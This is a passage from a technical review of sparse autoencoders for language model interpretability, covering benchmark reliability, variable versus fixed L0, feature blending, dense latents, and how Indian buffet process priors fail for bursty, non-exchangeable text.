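| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Differences between training runs add more noise. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder three times each. It nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary must reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages the first latents to represent general features. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. The other three were the combined RAVEL score and two scores for probing on 113 datasets, one using a single latent and the other using five. A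 modest benefit from variable L0 would be hard to detect with any other test in the suite.

Chanin also applied versions of three tests to 35 dictionaries trained on *SynthSAEBench* data. Probing scores tended to be higher for dictionaries closer to the true features, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the dictionaries could be expected to contain. With ten latents turned off, TPP had a correlation of about zero. SCR's correlation reached 0.65, but a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones, and with 500 latents turned off the correlation was −0.64. On Gemma, TPP and SCR scores both fell during training when 500 latents were turned off, as if training made the dictionaries worse. Chanin advises researchers to avoid TPP and SCR.

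Explanation scores and RAVEL need a real language model, so the artificial data cannot validate them. They call for some caution because Korznikov and colleagues, whom Chanin cites, found that random features matched trained dictionaries on explanation, probing and editing tests.

### Comparisons with fixed TopK

The previous section compared BatchTopK and VAEase with TopK on error and L0, and compared BatchTopK with TopK on damage to the language model's predictions as well. These comparisons are not evidence that the latents are easier to interpret. Ayonrinde lists automated explanations among the evaluations of Mutual Choice and Feature Choice, but the benefits he claims are better reconstruction and fewer dead latents.

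Yao and colleagues report far more interpretability tests for AdaptiveK, nearly all of them favorable:

| Test | Language model | Result for AdaptiveK | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Gemma-2-2B | Less than in SAEBench's dictionaries | The others trained on 2,000 times as much data |
| SCR | Pythia-160M | Much better than other designs | Unreliable test |
| TPP | Pythia-160M | Better than most; Matryoshka also does well | Unreliable test |
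| RAVEL | Gemma-2-2B | Combined score of 0.62, well above TopK | L0 only roughly equal |
| Probing | Gemma-2-2B | One latent gives 82% of the accuracy of all latents, more than in most designs | Only five datasets |

The RAVEL result is the strongest, because the combined score is repeatable and the gap is large. However, AdaptiveK's average L0 on this model was 214, while the nearest TopK dictionaries had 160 and 320. Except in the absorption test, all designs trained on the same 250,000 activations. In batches of 2,048, that is only about 120 training steps, so the results show which design learns most from very little data and may not hold for fully trained dictionaries. The low absorption could even result from the short training, if specific latents start firing in place of general ones only later.

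It is also unclear whether the variation in L0 caused any of these gains. Yao and colleagues varied the range of k only when testing reconstruction, and it made little difference there. In the one biomedical passage they compare, AdaptiveK's latents activated on technical terms, while those of a TopK dictionary also activated on words such as "been" and "groups". But the TopK dictionary had a k of 80, and one passage is weak evidence about 16,384 latents.

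*SynthSAEBench* compares five designs on artificial data, with L0 from 15 to 45. Matryoshka autoencoders, which here used BatchTopK, had the best F1, at about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored nearly the same. Ordinary classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97, so the activations allow a much better F1 than any of the designs achieved. Only Matching Pursuit used the same number of latents on every sample. It picks latents one at a time, subtracting each from the activation before picking the next. It had the best reconstruction but poor F1. This does not show that a fixed L0 is harmful, because Matching Pursuit also has a different encoder, and more overlap between features improved its reconstruction while making its latents worse.

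BatchTopK's variation in L0 does not always follow the content of the text. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, point out that a detector's output grows with the length of the activation vector as well as with how well its direction matches. Under BatchTopK, tokens with long activations can therefore claim extra latents whatever they mean. Many language models rescale activations to a standard length before each step of computation, so this length matters little to them. Naihin and Stambler replaced the usual detector output with a score that is, apart from a learned scale and offset, equal to

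‖x‖^a · cos(x, wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the detector's direction. With a = 1 this is the ordinary detector, and with a = 0 length has no effect. Training was free to choose a and settled at about 0.26.

On Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents and an average L0 of 80, the ordinary and the new dictionaries both explained 77% of the variance, but probing accuracy with a single latent was 66.7% for the ordinary dictionary and 80.8% for the new one. Most latents in the ordinary dictionary had no counterpart in a dictionary with the new kind of score, and 86% of the times these unmatched latents fired were on the quarter of tokens whose activation vectors had the largest norms. On tokens that activated latents found only in the new dictionary, the ordinary one used 328 latents on average, compared with 122 for the new one. Bussmann and colleagues normalized their GPT-2 activations, so differences in norm don't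 explain the spread they found, but elsewhere a large L0 may only reflect a large norm.

The new score also improved probing under per-token TopK, by 5 to 7 percentage points, so the problem is not unique to variable designs. The ordinary detector did better in some cases, such as probing for sentiment. Explanation scores hardly changed, with a language model judging 20.1% of the ordinary latents interpretable and 21.3% of the new ones. A latent that responds to length can apparently be about as easy to describe as one that responds to meaning, so explanation scores alone are not enough to establish that a dictionary covers the right features.

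### What a wrong L0 does to features

The earlier example of 50 known features, 11 of them active on average, comes from *Sparse but Wrong*. Besides the BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 5 and 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one with an L0 of 18. Setting L0 too low did more damage than setting it too high. At 18, some latents were blends of features but many were still correct, while at 5, every latent contained parts of other features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected.

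Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a smaller model with five features, two of them active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. When they lowered L0 from 2 to 1.8, the latents for those four each picked up part of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead tended to be absent in the presence of the others, their latents picked up a negative part of its direction. The latents did not blend features that were uncorrelated. Negative correlations are very common in language, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

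This blending can lower squared error. Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, each have strength 1. A occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with B on another 40%, and only one latent may be active at a time. If that latent points along A, the reconstruction misses B whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4. If it points along a mixture of 60% A and 40% B, the error is 0.31 when A is alone and 0.08 when both are present, for an average of 0.15 over all inputs.

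Blending is also hard to undo. In the model with 50 features, an autoencoder whose L0 gradually fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end. JumpReLU autoencoders stayed close to an L0 of 11 over a wide range of penalties, which suggests a design with a flexible L0 can sometimes find the right average by itself.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of blending in real models. Blended latents overlap, which raises the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The similarity had a clear minimum for Llama and a long, nearly flat stretch for Gemma, but for both it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, which is also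 where probing performance peaked. They consider this measure better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the exact optimum.

The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. In a dictionary of only 25 latents trained on the 50 artificial features, blending was weakest, though still present, near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The right L0 for a real dictionary is thus the number of a token's active features that the dictionary can cover, which is smaller than the token's total. In the buffet process, α is that total, so it would be too high a target for a small dictionary.

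Probing may also favor a higher L0 than other tests. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that as L0 rose, probing improved but explanations based on token patterns got worse. *SynthSAEBench* suggests why. At a higher L0, latents caught more occurrences of their features but were also active on more tokens without them, so recall rose and precision fell. A probe can ignore weak false activations by using a higher threshold, but an explanation has to account for them. In Chanin's tests, the latents' directions still matched the true features well at a high L0, but for most designs F1 fell once L0 passed a certain point. The probing peak near 200 is therefore good evidence against a very low L0, but someone who wants to read each latent as on or off may need an L0 below 200.

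### From a correct average to a correct count per token

A sparse autoencoder can have the right average L0 and still use the wrong number of features on many tokens. If the number of features per token followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 11, then 42% of tokens would have more than 11. TopK with k = 11 would have to leave out features on all of those tokens.

A theorem in *Sparse but Wrong* applies to this case. It assumes TopK, perpendicular features, one latent per feature and no offsets. If some inputs have more than k active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the average error. Tilting latent i slightly toward feature j, by an amount ε, changes the error by about

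−2ε · P · (average of mᵢmⱼ)

where P is the probability that latent i is active while feature j is present but left out, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the two features' strengths on those inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the theorem to explain what happens when k is below the true average, but its condition concerns individual inputs. TopK therefore has an incentive to blend even when k equals the average, unless no token has more than k features.

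The theorem leaves out the offsets in real autoencoders, which can absorb some of the error, but a small example shows that the incentive remains with them. Suppose that features A and B each occur on half of all tokens, independently and with varying strengths, so the average number per token is one. On the quarter of tokens with both, TopK with k = 1 drops the weaker feature. B is therefore missing from the reconstruction a third of the time when latent A is active, and never when latent A is inactive. Adding a little of B to latent A reduces the error, even though the features are independent and the average L0 is right. BatchTopK with the same average can keep both features where both occur and none where neither does, so no feature is missing from the reconstruction.

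This argument supports a variable L0, but it does not establish how large the benefit is. TopK drops the weakest features, for which the incentive to blend is smallest. A larger k would reduce the number of tokens that lose features, but it would give other tokens extra latents. If the number of active features per token followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 50, k would have to be about 67 for only 1% of tokens to lose any, and a typical token would then have 17 latents too many. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not train plain TopK autoencoders, which they expect to behave like BatchTopK. Researchers could test this by training both types on the same artificial features at the correct average L0 and comparing the blending.

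A sparse autoencoder could activate the correct number of latents on each token and still activate the wrong ones. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to become purer and others more blended, so they suspect that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK on probing at high L0. These thresholds may therefore matter more than the total number of active latents.

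### Latents that are active on many tokens

Trained dictionaries usually contain some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, called dense latents. These are hard to describe from the texts that activate them, and some researchers have tried to remove them with extra penalties. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether they are a by-product of training the dictionary. They removed the directions of one dictionary's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the language model.

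Sun and colleagues could explain what many of the dense latents represent, though fewer than half. Some track the position in a sentence, paragraph or text. Others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words, or promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing the pair's direction changed that uncertainty far more than removing a random latent did. Another group seems to track whatever the current topic is, so the same latent means different things in different texts. They suspect that some of the unexplained latents are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

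A prior that makes every feature rare would work against such latents, but the buffet process can also produce common features. With α = 50, the expected number of features with a probability above 0.1 is about 115 when α is the only parameter, about 111 with c = 1 and σ = 0.5, and practically zero with c = 100,000. A concentration chosen to produce millions of rare features would therefore exclude the dense ones. By the earlier calculations, the penalty for activating a latent that is on for one token in ten is 3.2 bits under the beta-Bernoulli model and 8.6 bits under an L0 penalty, so a frequency-dependent penalty would penalize dense latents less. The binary autoencoder of Cho and colleagues, by contrast, avoids frequent latents, and its good interpretability scores may partly come from leaving out real information that is hard to describe.

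Dense latents also fit the beta-Bernoulli model badly because many of them are not independent. Most of those active on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Strengths can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. The beta-Bernoulli model treats the two as independent and counts them as two features. If each is active on a different half of the tokens, the model needs two bits per token to record which is on, although one bit is enough. Position in a sentence is always present and only its value changes, so a list of features that switch on and off describes it poorly. Sun and colleagues suggest autoencoders that set aside some capacity for dense directions.

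## Exchangeability, and how language model activations break it

The Indian buffet process treats tokens as exchangeable, so their order makes no difference. Running text violates this assumption because neighboring tokens tend to share a topic and activations change over the course of a text. Shuffling the activations before training removes their order but does not solve most of the problem. If rare features occur in bursts, as many rare words do, a given amount of text contains far fewer distinct rare features than the priors predict.

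### Four properties of a sequence

We can represent a feature as a sequence with a 1 for each token that has it and a 0 for each token that doesn't. This sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. Exchangeability is easy to confuse with three other properties. The values are independent if knowing some of them doesn't change the probabilities of the rest. They are identically distributed if each position has the same chance of a 1. The sequence is stationary if, in addition, the probabilities for any block of neighboring values don't depend on where the block starts.

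| Sequence | Independent | Identically distributed | Stationary | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses of a fair coin | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tosses of one coin with an unknown bias | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A fair toss, after which each value repeats the last with probability 0.9 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Tosses of a different coin each time, with known and unequal biases | yes | no | no | no |
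| Fair tosses, except that the second value copies the first | no | yes | no | no |

The coin with an unknown bias is the beta-Bernoulli model for a single feature. Each time the feature occurs, it becomes more likely to occur again, but the order of the occurrences doesn't affect the probability of the sequence.

In the third row, the sequence 1100 has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0405, and 1010 has probability 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.0005. An exchangeable model assigns them the same probability because both contain two ones. Text is more like this row than the one above it, since a topic present on one token is usually still present on the next.

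### De Finetti's theorem and the paintbox

The list of probabilities behind the buffet is one example of the hidden quantity θ that de Finetti's theorem guarantees for every endless exchangeable sequence:

P(z₁, …, z_N) = average over θ of P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(z_N | θ)

For a single feature, θ is the feature's frequency π. The theorem applies only to infinite sequences. Suppose there are only two tokens, and exactly one of them, picked with equal probability, has the feature. The pair is exchangeable, but no choice of π can produce it, because two tosses of the same coin agree at least half the time and these two tokens never agree.

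Exchangeable models are awkward for text because they give every pair of items the same correlation, so the previous token predicts the current one no better than a token from a different book does.

With many features, θ must specify which combinations occur and how often. In *Feature allocations, probability functions, and paintboxes*, Broderick, Pitman and Jordan (2013) represent θ as a paintbox. Each feature has its own color, which covers part of the interval from 0 to 1, and the colors may overlap. Each item is generated by drawing a number uniformly from the interval, and it has every feature whose color covers that number. The colored regions can also be random. Every exchangeable feature allocation has such a paintbox, provided that every item shares its exact combination of features with another item.

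In the earlier example, animals appear on 2% of tokens and half of those animals are birds. The "animal" feature covers the interval from 0 to 0.02, and "bird" covers 0 to 0.01. A draw of 0.007 gives the token both features, 0.015 gives it only "animal", and anything above 0.02 gives it neither. The tokens are exchangeable, and every token with "bird" also has "animal".

The Indian buffet process can't represent this dependence between features. Given the feature frequencies, it switches features on independently, so the overlap of any two regions must equal the product of their lengths. Here the product is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so only one bird token in 50 would also be an animal token. The process therefore assumes considerably more than exchangeability, and its independence assumption would be wrong even if the tokens came in random order.

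The extra assumption comes with a convenient property of the beta-Bernoulli formula, which uses only the column totals of the table. Take four tokens and two labeled features that each occur on two of them. The features can coincide on both of their tokens, on one, or on none. If only the totals matter, a table of any of these kinds has the same probability as a table of the others. Write p₁₁ for the length of the interval painted with both colors, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for the lengths with only one, and p₀₀ for the unpainted length. The averages of p₁₁²p₀₀², p₁₁p₁₀p₀₁p₀₀ and p₁₀²p₀₁² are then equal, so

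average of (p₁₀p₀₁ − p₁₁p₀₀)² = 0

A square that averages zero is always zero, so p₁₀p₀₁ = p₁₁p₀₀, which is the condition for the two features to be independent. Broderick and colleagues prove more generally that if the probability of a table depends only on its column totals, the features are independent given their frequencies, apart from features that occur on just one item each. Making α random, as Battiston and colleagues allow, does not remove this independence, because a single α then applies to the whole data set.

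Flores, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Dependent Feature Allocation Model Based on Random Fields*, give the example of diabetes and hypertension, which should be correlated. The usual priors draw the frequencies of the two conditions separately. Drawing them jointly would not be enough, because each patient would still get the conditions independently, even if both were common in the same data set. Flores and colleagues also note that patients can resemble one another or come in a meaningful order, which independent sampling ignores.

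### What the standard losses assume about tokens

Ordinary sparse autoencoders make a slightly stronger assumption than the buffet process. Lubana and colleagues prove this from the form of the loss. Over T tokens, the loss is a sum with one term per token:

Σₜ (‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λR(zₜ))

where R is the penalty on the code zₜ. Since a penalty corresponds to minus the logarithm of a prior, a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of priors, with the same factor for every token. The codes are therefore independent and identically distributed under the prior. TopK and BatchTopK have a constraint in place of a penalty, and for these Lubana and colleagues write the constraint as a sum over tokens and add it to the loss with a multiplier.

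For BatchTopK the result is only approximate. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents in a batch, so a token that uses more leaves fewer for the rest. The counts per token remain exchangeable but are not independent, with a correlation of −1/(n − 1) between any two of the n tokens. In a batch of several thousand tokens, the difference is negligible.

It follows that L0 has the same distribution at every position in a text, which Lubana and colleagues call time-invariant sparsity. They take this to mean that the number of active concepts stays roughly constant. That is right for TopK, which fixes the number at k. For the other designs, only the distribution is constant, and the number can differ widely between tokens. A prior also only sets expectations, so a JumpReLU dictionary can still use more latents late in a text if the activations require them.

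The buffet process also gives L0 the same distribution at every position. Its tokens depend on one another only through the unknown feature frequencies. Once a billion tokens have been used to estimate those frequencies precisely, assuming exchangeability is almost the same as assuming independence.

### What the activations look like

Lubana and colleagues tested these assumptions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using texts from the Pile, a large public collection. First they measured what they call intrinsic dimension. They took the activations at one position, say the hundredth token, from many texts, scaled each to length one, and computed

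d = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity between activations from different texts)

If the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, d equals k. In both models, d rose steadily with position. Shuffling the positions within each text left d nearly flat, so the rise depends on position.

They read the increase in d as a growing number of concepts per activation. The measure doesn't support that reading very well, because it is computed by comparing texts with one another, not by counting the features in a single activation. Suppose each activation has exactly one active feature. If all texts have the same feature at the first position, d is 1 there. If the texts are spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features at a later position, d is 100, although L0 is still 1. Conversely, if every activation contained the same 50 features at the same strengths, d would be 1, although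 L0 would be 50.

The measure d has two further weaknesses as a feature count. It can't exceed the number of entries in an activation, so it can't count features in superposition. It also falls when all activations share a component. If half of each activation's squared length lies in one shared direction, d is at most 4, whatever the rest contains. So d could rise because the shared component shrinks as texts diverge from similar openings. The rise is still good evidence that activations are not stationary. One could test whether the number of features grows by plotting the average L0 of a JumpReLU dictionary against position, preferably after removing the influence of activation length.

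In a second measurement, Lubana and colleagues projected each activation onto the space spanned by the earlier activations in the same text, which gives the weighted sum of those activations closest to it. With 500 tokens of context, the projection captured up to 80% of the variance. Their fitted curves reach between 55% and 60% by position 100.

The 80% overstates how predictable a token is. The projection fits its weights to the same activation it is meant to match, and it has 500 weights to match the 2,304 numbers of a Gemma-2-2B activation. Even 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance. Lubana and colleagues compare with random directions, but 500 activations from an unrelated text would be a fairer comparison, since they too would cover many of the directions in which activations vary most. In another experiment on Gemma, an attention layer had to compute the weights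 and could only average over earlier tokens. It explained 29% to 40% of the variance, depending on the kind of text. Context clearly matters, but probably less than the 80% suggests.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* studies individual latents in BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. When a latent activates, the model's activation has an unusually large component along that latent's direction. The paper measures how much of this excess remains a given number of tokens later, where 1 means all of it and 0 means the component is back to its average. The excess faded more slowly in real documents than in texts assembled from sentences of different documents. The sentences were intact in both, so the difference must come from the document as a whole.

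They then tried to improve the reconstruction of a token by adding the latents that had been active some tokens earlier, each with a fitted weight. This reduced the error on new text only if the earlier latents came from the same document, and the reduction was smaller for longer gaps. Signals lasted much longer for some latents than for others. However, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* measures the component along a latent's direction, which can stay high without the latent activating again, for instance because another latent with a similar direction is active instead.

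Tokens in a text can be correlated with their context and still be exchangeable. A hidden topic, for example, could make all of a text's tokens alike, in any order, which is consistent with de Finetti's theorem. But the correlation also weakens with distance, and an exchangeable model can't reproduce this. A single list of frequencies for the whole data set also can't explain why tokens from the same document resemble each other more than tokens from different documents do.

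### When nearby activations get different latents

Lubana and colleagues also describe how a tight limit on L0 affects the way an autoencoder represents smoothly varying activations. Suppose the activations near some point fill a curved surface of m dimensions and the autoencoder may use only K latents per token. Reconstructions from a fixed set of K latents can vary in at most K dimensions. If K is less than m, they can't follow the surface, so an accurate autoencoder has to use different sets of latents for nearby points. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching. A smooth change over the course of a text can then look like a series of abrupt ones.

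The main text states the result for K ≤ m, but the proof covers only K < m. When K = m the result can fail, since K latents can exactly reproduce a flat patch of K dimensions. The proof also needs the error to be practically zero. If some error is allowed, one set of latents can reconstruct every point in a small enough neighborhood. In the 2026 conference version, Lubana and colleagues removed the proposition from the section on priors.

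The link between the rise in intrinsic dimension and the proposition is also weaker than it seems, because the m in the proof is a local dimension, while d measures how widely the activations spread overall. A curve that winds through 100 perpendicular directions can have a d of 100 but a local dimension of 1. We don't yet know whether real activations have more local dimensions than a typical L0 allows.

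### Shuffled training data

Researchers usually shuffle activations from many texts before training a dictionary. Shuffling makes any list exchangeable, whatever it contains, so nobody can learn anything from the order of the shuffled tokens.

Shuffling the tokens reorders the rows of the table but doesn't change what is in each row. The feature for birds still appears on the same tokens as the feature for animals, so the priors' assumption that features are independent fails just as badly on shuffled data.

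Shuffling also discards information about which activations came from the same document. Each activation still carries traces of the earlier text, because the language model had processed that text when it computed the activation. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* shows that the discarded information has some value, because earlier latents helped the reconstruction only when they came from the right document.

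The most important limitation of shuffling for counting features is that it doesn't change which features the data contain. If 1,000 documents contain 3,000 distinct features, they still contain 3,000 after shuffling. Shuffling can make these documents look like a well-mixed sample, but the next 1,000 will contain features that can't be predicted from that sample.

Shuffling helps when the pool is much larger than the sample. A million tokens drawn from a million documents include roughly one token per document, and such tokens are close to independent. This requires running the language model on far more text than the dictionary is trained on. Another option is to treat documents as the items. Documents picked at random from a large collection are exchangeable even though their tokens are not. Teh and Görür did this with newsgroup posts, and in genetics each item is a person.

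### Counting features that come in bursts

An invented example gives an idea of how much bursts can matter. Suppose that a feature is present on one token in 100,000 on average. In a million independent tokens it should occur about ten times, and the chance of missing it altogether is

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 0.00005

Now suppose that documents are 1,000 tokens long and that the feature occurs 100 times in one document out of every 10,000 and nowhere else. This could be a feature for the rules of an obscure board game. The average frequency is still one in 100,000. But a million tokens are now only 1,000 documents, and the chance that none of them is about the game is

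(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

Reducing this to 0.00005 takes 100 times as much text. In general, if a rare feature comes in bursts of g occurrences, N tokens reveal it about as reliably as N/g independent tokens would. Tests for dead latents have the same weakness. If a latent is active on one token in a million, in bursts of 100, it has about a 90% chance of never activating in 10 million tokens of whole documents and so being counted as dead.

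Nobody has measured g for the features of a language model, and it surely varies from feature to feature. A feature for nouns hardly fires in bursts. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* gives some reason to expect bursts from features that reflect the subject of a text. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that features for meaning and intent stay nearly constant throughout a sequence.

If every feature came in bursts of 100, the growth formulas would apply with N/100 in place of N. For a billion tokens and α = 50, this gives:

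| Settings | Distinct features, independent tokens | Distinct features, bursts of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| α only | 1,065 | 835 |
| c = 100,000 | 46 million | 23 million |
| c = 1, σ = 0.5 | 3.6 million | 360,000 |

The damage is greatest where the prior expects the most rare features. With α alone there are few of them to lose.

With bursts, forecasts of undiscovered features also become unreliable. Among N exchangeable items, a feature that occurs on only one item is equally likely to be on any of them, so it is on the last item with probability 1/N. The features that occur only on the last item are the ones that were new when it arrived. The expected number of new features on the last item is therefore the expected number of features that occur on only one item, divided by N. This holds for the buffet process with any parameters and for every other exchangeable prior.

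Suppose the language model has 1,000 features like the one for the board game, each about a different game. On average, 1,000 documents contain about 95 of them, each on at least 100 tokens. Because none occurs on just one token, the rule implies that there is nothing left to discover, although about 905 features are missing.

Counting by document corrects this. Of the 95 features, about 90 occur in only one document, so the rule predicts 90/1,000 = 0.09 new features in the next document. The right answer is 905 × 1/10,000, which is also about 0.09. The rule works here because the documents are exchangeable. On shuffled tokens, the rule correctly forecasts new features in further tokens from the same 1,000 documents, but not in new documents.

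### Which predictions survive

Some of the priors' predictions rely only on averages, and bursts do not affect them. Others need independent tokens, independent features, or both.

| Prediction | What happens in text |
|---|---|
| Average L0 is the sum of all feature frequencies | Holds, because averages add up whether or not features are independent |
| An endless list of features needs a Zipf exponent above 1 | Holds, because it follows from a finite average L0 |
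| Distinct features grow as N^σ | The exponent survives if rare features all come in bursts of similar size, but the total is lower |
| L0 varies no more than a Poisson count | Fails if enough features occur together |
| L0 has the same distribution at every position | Fails at the start of a text and is doubtful elsewhere |
| The number of distinct features stays close to its mean | Fails if a document brings in many features at once |
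| Features seen once give the rate of new ones | Fails for tokens but can hold for documents |
| A feature's past count gives its chance on the next token | Fails, because recent occurrences matter more |

The growth exponent is less secure than the first two results. It seems plausible that the rarest features come in the largest bursts. If so, the number of distinct features would at first grow more slowly than σ implies, and a fitted σ would reflect both the bursts and the frequencies.

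The spread in the number of distinct features depends on which features appear in the same documents. If the 1,000 board-game features appear in separate documents, the number found in 1,000 documents has a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of about 9. If they all belong to one game and always appear together, the mean is still 95, but the number is either 0 or 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 290. The buffet process therefore gives ranges for its totals that are far too narrow.

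The predicted chance of a repeat can be wrong by an even larger factor. In the version with α alone, a feature that has occurred once in a million tokens has a predicted chance of about one in a million of occurring on the next token. If that occurrence started a burst like those above, the true chance is about one in ten until the document ends.

The frequency-based penalty from the beta-Bernoulli model has the same error. At an average frequency of one in 100,000, each activation takes 16.6 bits to encode, so a document with 100 of them takes about 1,660 bits. A code that first used 13 bits to mark the document as being about the game, and then used a frequency of one in ten, would take only about 480 bits in total. The penalty on a topic's latent would therefore be more than three times too large in the documents where that topic comes up.

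## Models that allow features to depend on context

Statisticians have built several priors that drop the assumption that tokens are exchangeable or that features are independent, and interpretability researchers have built three kinds of sparse autoencoder that use the order of the tokens. With an average L0 of 50 and no discount, the priors predict from about 230 distinct features to 500 million in a billion tokens, depending on how they model context. The autoencoders mostly reconstruct activations about as well as ordinary ones, but they do not predict the number of features.

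### Features that belong to a document

The simplest change is to give each document its own feature frequencies, which Thibaux and Jordan do with a hierarchy of beta processes. One beta process draws a frequency πₖ for each feature in the whole collection, as before. Each document j then draws its own frequency for that feature,

pⱼₖ ~ Beta(dπₖ, d(1 − πₖ))

and its tokens switch the feature on independently with probability pⱼₖ. The mean of pⱼₖ is πₖ, so the average L0 is still α. If d is large, all documents have nearly the same frequencies and the model reduces to the ordinary buffet process. If d is small, a rare feature is missing from most documents and common in a few. Tokens remain exchangeable within a document, but not across documents.

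This hierarchy produces the bursts of the previous section. In a document of n tokens, a rare feature occurs nπₖ times on average, but the probability that it occurs at all is only about

πₖ · d · (1/d + 1/(d + 1) + … + 1/(d + n − 1))

The average size of a burst is the first number divided by the second, which is about 100 for documents of 1,000 tokens and d = 1.45. A billion tokens therefore contain about as many distinct features as the ordinary buffet process predicts for 10 million tokens, which is 835 for α = 50.

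A single d doesn't suit all features, however. If nouns make up 20% of tokens overall, d = 1.45 implies that fewer than 1% of tokens are nouns in more than a quarter of documents. A realistic model would need a larger d for grammatical features than for topical ones. *Bayesian Analysis of Generalized Hierarchical Indian Buffet Processes* (James, Lee and Pandey, 2023) extends the hierarchy to tables whose entries can take values other than 0 and 1, which might allow modeling activation strengths as well.

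### Features that persist

The hierarchy ignores the order of tokens within a document, but the Markov Indian buffet process uses it by letting each feature persist from one token to the next. This process is the main component of the infinite factorial hidden Markov model, which models a sequence with an unlimited number of hidden on/off variables. *Infinite Factorial Finite State Machine for Blind Multiuser Channel Estimation* (2018) describes the process as a table whose columns are chains of states that evolve independently of each other.

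Feature k has a probability aₖ of switching on when it is off, and a probability bₖ of staying on when it is on. aₖ is drawn from Beta(α/K, 1), as in the ordinary model, and bₖ from another beta distribution. Each feature's chain starts in the off state, and the model is the limit as K goes to infinity.

Until a feature first appears, its chain behaves like repeated tosses of a coin with probability aₖ. The expected number of distinct features after N tokens is therefore αH_N, exactly as in the ordinary buffet process. But α is no longer the average L0. Suppose that every feature stays on for g tokens on average. A feature with switching probability a is then on for a share a/(a + 1/g) of the tokens, and adding up over all features gives

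average L0 = α ln(1 + g)

For g = 100, this is 4.6α, so an average L0 of 50 requires α = 10.8. A billion tokens then contain only about 230 distinct features.

Because all chains start in the off state, the expected L0 rises from 10.8 on the first token to about 48 on the hundredth. If the chains restarted with each text, the model would predict growth early in the text, similar to what Lubana and colleagues inferred from their measurements of dimension.

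Persistence also reduces the number of bits needed to encode long runs. Suppose that a feature is on for one token in 100,000, in runs of about 100 tokens. Under the Markov model, a run of 100 takes 23.3 bits to start, 1.4 bits to continue and 6.6 bits to end, or about 31 in total. Under the beta-Bernoulli model with independent tokens, the same run takes 1,660 bits.

### Sharing features with similar tokens

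Gershman, Frazier and Blei (2011), in *Distance Dependent Infinite Latent Feature Models*, modify the Indian buffet process to use distances between items, which for text could be the number of tokens between them. A decay function f turns each distance into a weight, with f(0) = 1. When the items come in order, hᵢ is the sum of the weights of customer i (the ith item) and all earlier customers. Customer i takes a Poisson(α/hᵢ) number of new dishes. For each existing dish, customer i picks either itself or an earlier customer at random, with probability proportional to the weight, and takes the dish if it picked an earlier customer who took it. If f = 1 at every distance, then hᵢ = i and the model reduces to the ordinary Indian buffet process.

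The expected number of distinct features is the sum of α/hᵢ over all tokens, so it depends heavily on the weight f gives distant tokens. If f(distance) = e^(−distance/100), the total weight hᵢ levels off at about 100. With α = 50, one new feature then appears every two tokens indefinitely, which makes 500 million in a billion tokens. Old features disappear once no nearby token has them, which is implausible for language, where a topic can return after a long absence. If f instead levels off at 0.001, a token can still inherit features from any earlier token, and the expected number of features falls about a thousandfold, to about 460,000.

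Miller, Griffiths and Jordan (2012), in *The Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Process*, describe similarity with a tree. Its leaves are the items, and every path from the root to a leaf has a total length of 1. Their prior generates the table as follows:

1. For each of K features, draw πₖ from Beta(α/K, 1).
2. Give the root of the tree the value 0.
3. Move down the tree. Along an edge of length t, a 0 becomes a 1 with probability 1 − (1 − πₖ)^t, and a 1 stays a 1.
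4. Item i has feature k if its leaf ends up with the value 1.
5. Let K go to infinity.

Since every path has length 1, each item has feature k with probability πₖ whatever the shape of the tree, and the number of features per item still follows a Poisson(α) distribution. Related items share part of their path, so they tend to share features. The number of distinct features has a Poisson distribution with mean

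α(ψ(1 + L) − ψ(1))

where L is the total length of all edges and ψ is the digamma function. If every edge runs directly from the root to a leaf, L equals N and the mean is αH_N.

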